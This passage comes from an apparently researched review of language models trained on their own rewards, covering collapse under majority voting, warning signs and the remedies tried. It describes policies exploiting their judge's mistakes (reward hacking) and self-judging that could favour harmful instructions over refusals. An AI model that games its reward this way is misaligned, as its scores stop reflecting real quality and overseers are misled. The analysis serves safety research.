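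The control run in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment suggests instead that the reward caused the failure, because the same algorithm kept improving the model with correct answers long after majority voting had failed. The evidence is mixed on whether the reward also caused the self-rewarding decline in Wang and colleagues' table. Two rounds with an external reward model, helped by the benchmarks' correct answers, raised Llama 2 to 59.4%, whereas self-rewarding lowered it to 40.1%, which suggests that bad labels caused most of the damage. On Llama 3, however, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 82.1% in the second round even with the external reward model.

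A model's average score on the training task can also rise while the model gets worse in other ways. Lin cites earlier work by Wu and colleagues in which repeated training made first attempts more accurate but made answers less varied and weakened performance on unfamiliar problems. In Lin's own experiments, gains on the training problems didn't carry over to harder programming problems or to problems in languages other than English.

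### Can anyone see the decline coming?

The training score doesn't help predict a decline, because it keeps rising. In Shafayat and colleagues' run, the score and the KL divergence both jumped suddenly just as accuracy fell. Such a jump is a reason to return to an earlier checkpoint, but it comes too late to serve as a warning. Lin found that a decline typically began around step 17 of a 20-step run, so a check between runs would also come too late to prevent it.

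Some signs appear earlier. He and colleagues saw the policy's uncertainty about its next token fall faster under majority voting than in training with correct answers. Answers that become shorter or repetitive reveal two of the other failures. In preference training, a developer could watch for judge scores that bunch near the maximum, as they did in Meta-Rewarding, or for a fall in agreement between successive judges. CREAM's measure of this agreement, C, dropped from 0.89 to 0.81 in the last round, while accuracy was slipping, but one drop is too little evidence for a rule.

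The starting model affects how long training lasts before it fails. He et al. trained seven models by majority vote, with settings chosen to speed up failure, and recorded the step at which the reward's agreement with the correct answers fell below 1%. That step ranged from 14 to 195. Models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers. He et al. say the test needs no correct answers, but they define agreement by comparing each reward with the one the correct answer would have earned. As defined, the test could save computing time for a team with an answer key, but a team without one couldn't use it to decide when to stop.

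### What happens to harmlessness?

Repeated self-training could also change how often an assistant refuses requests it should refuse. Yuan and colleagues ran no safety evaluation, but they suggest that safety might improve over the rounds because a better judge could catch harmful answers that an earlier one missed.

Their scoring prompt gives a reason to expect the opposite, because none of its five points is for avoiding harm. Suppose someone asks how to get into a former flatmate's email account. Clear, complete instructions could earn all five points, while a polite refusal might earn one for relevance. Training would then favour the instructions over the refusal, unless the judge applied a standard that its prompt doesn't mention. Meta-Rewarding uses the same five criteria, and its meta-judge checks how well each judgement follows them, which could strengthen the effect.

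The published results don't show which effect is larger. The tests in both papers measure how helpful or accurate an answer is, and the benchmarks for CREAM cover science, common sense and mathematics. The assistant trained with internal coherence maximization scored well on safety, which is more encouraging. But its labels explicitly covered harmlessness, and the labelling model produced them only once, before reinforcement learning began.

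Testing for a change would take little effort. A developer could give the model the same harmful requests before and after each round, along with harmless requests that sound similar, such as how to recover one's own email account. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe.

### Adding a little outside signal

Shafayat and colleagues avoided the collapse with very few labels. They held back 1% of the competition problems, about 174, with their correct answers, and stopped training when accuracy on these problems peaked. At that point, accuracy on the other test sets was also close to its best.

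They also tried two remedies that require no correct answers during training. The first was to collect the original model's majority answers before training and keep them fixed. This made training much more stable and gave about the same accuracy as updating the answers at every step. It is the closest thing to a direct test of a frozen judge against an updated one, and it favours the frozen one, at least for mathematics. The second was to train only on the one-third of problems where the original model's attempts agreed most often. The policy kept improving over three passes through these problems and reached about the same accuracy as training on the full set with correct answers.

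One compromise is to let the judge change more slowly than the policy. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Co-Rewarding, which takes its labels from a slowly updated copy of the model and also checks whether answers agree across rephrased questions. Another method, TTRL-Guard, tries to intervene before a wrong majority answer completely displaces the correct one. According to the survey, these safeguards reduce the problem, but the reward still comes from the model's own answers.

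A good external judge can help. Wang and colleagues used one instead of the previous round's model to calculate C, while the policy's own judge still chose the winners. After one round, this raised Llama 2's average from 48.8% to 50.2% but made almost no difference to Llama 3. Meta-Rewarding had less success when a 34-billion-parameter reward model chose the winning answers. The win rate after one round was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% when the 8-billion-parameter policy judged itself, perhaps because the larger model favoured long answers.

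Another option is to keep using old labels. DICE replayed them, which brought a modest gain. That experiment lasted only two rounds, so it doesn't show whether replay would prevent a later decline. Replayed pairs also become less relevant as the policy's answers change.

Tasks with checkable answers offer a steadier signal. In a study by He and colleagues, small Qwen3 models judged their own solutions to a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but can be checked with a line of arithmetic. Around step 200, the judge's accuracy fell as the policy began to exploit its mistakes. It then partly recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. An instruction-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The untuned version worked with only one of two judging prompts, so the method seems to require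 a model that can follow the judging instructions.

Zhou's judge, by contrast, accepted most of the wrong answers to school mathematics problems until it had to give its own answer first. Checking those answers meant following someone else's reasoning, whereas checking the puzzle answer requires only a calculation. A summary is even harder to check, because the judge must decide what matters in the post.

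A developer might therefore use checkable tasks to keep a judge accurate while it scores open-ended answers. This could teach it to read carefully and notice contradictions, but the benefit might not carry over to matters of taste. Mahan and colleagues' reasoning judge, for example, became slightly worse at judging other kinds of answers after training on mathematics, coding and logic.

For summaries and advice, human comparisons of the policy's latest answers are still the most relevant outside signal. A team with 2,000 labels could use 1,600 as seed data and save 100 for each of four later rounds. A hundred comparisons measure judge accuracy only to within about ten points, which is enough to detect a collapse but not a gradual decline. Saving more labels for later rounds would probably weaken the model at the start, since SPA did worse with fewer seed pairs.
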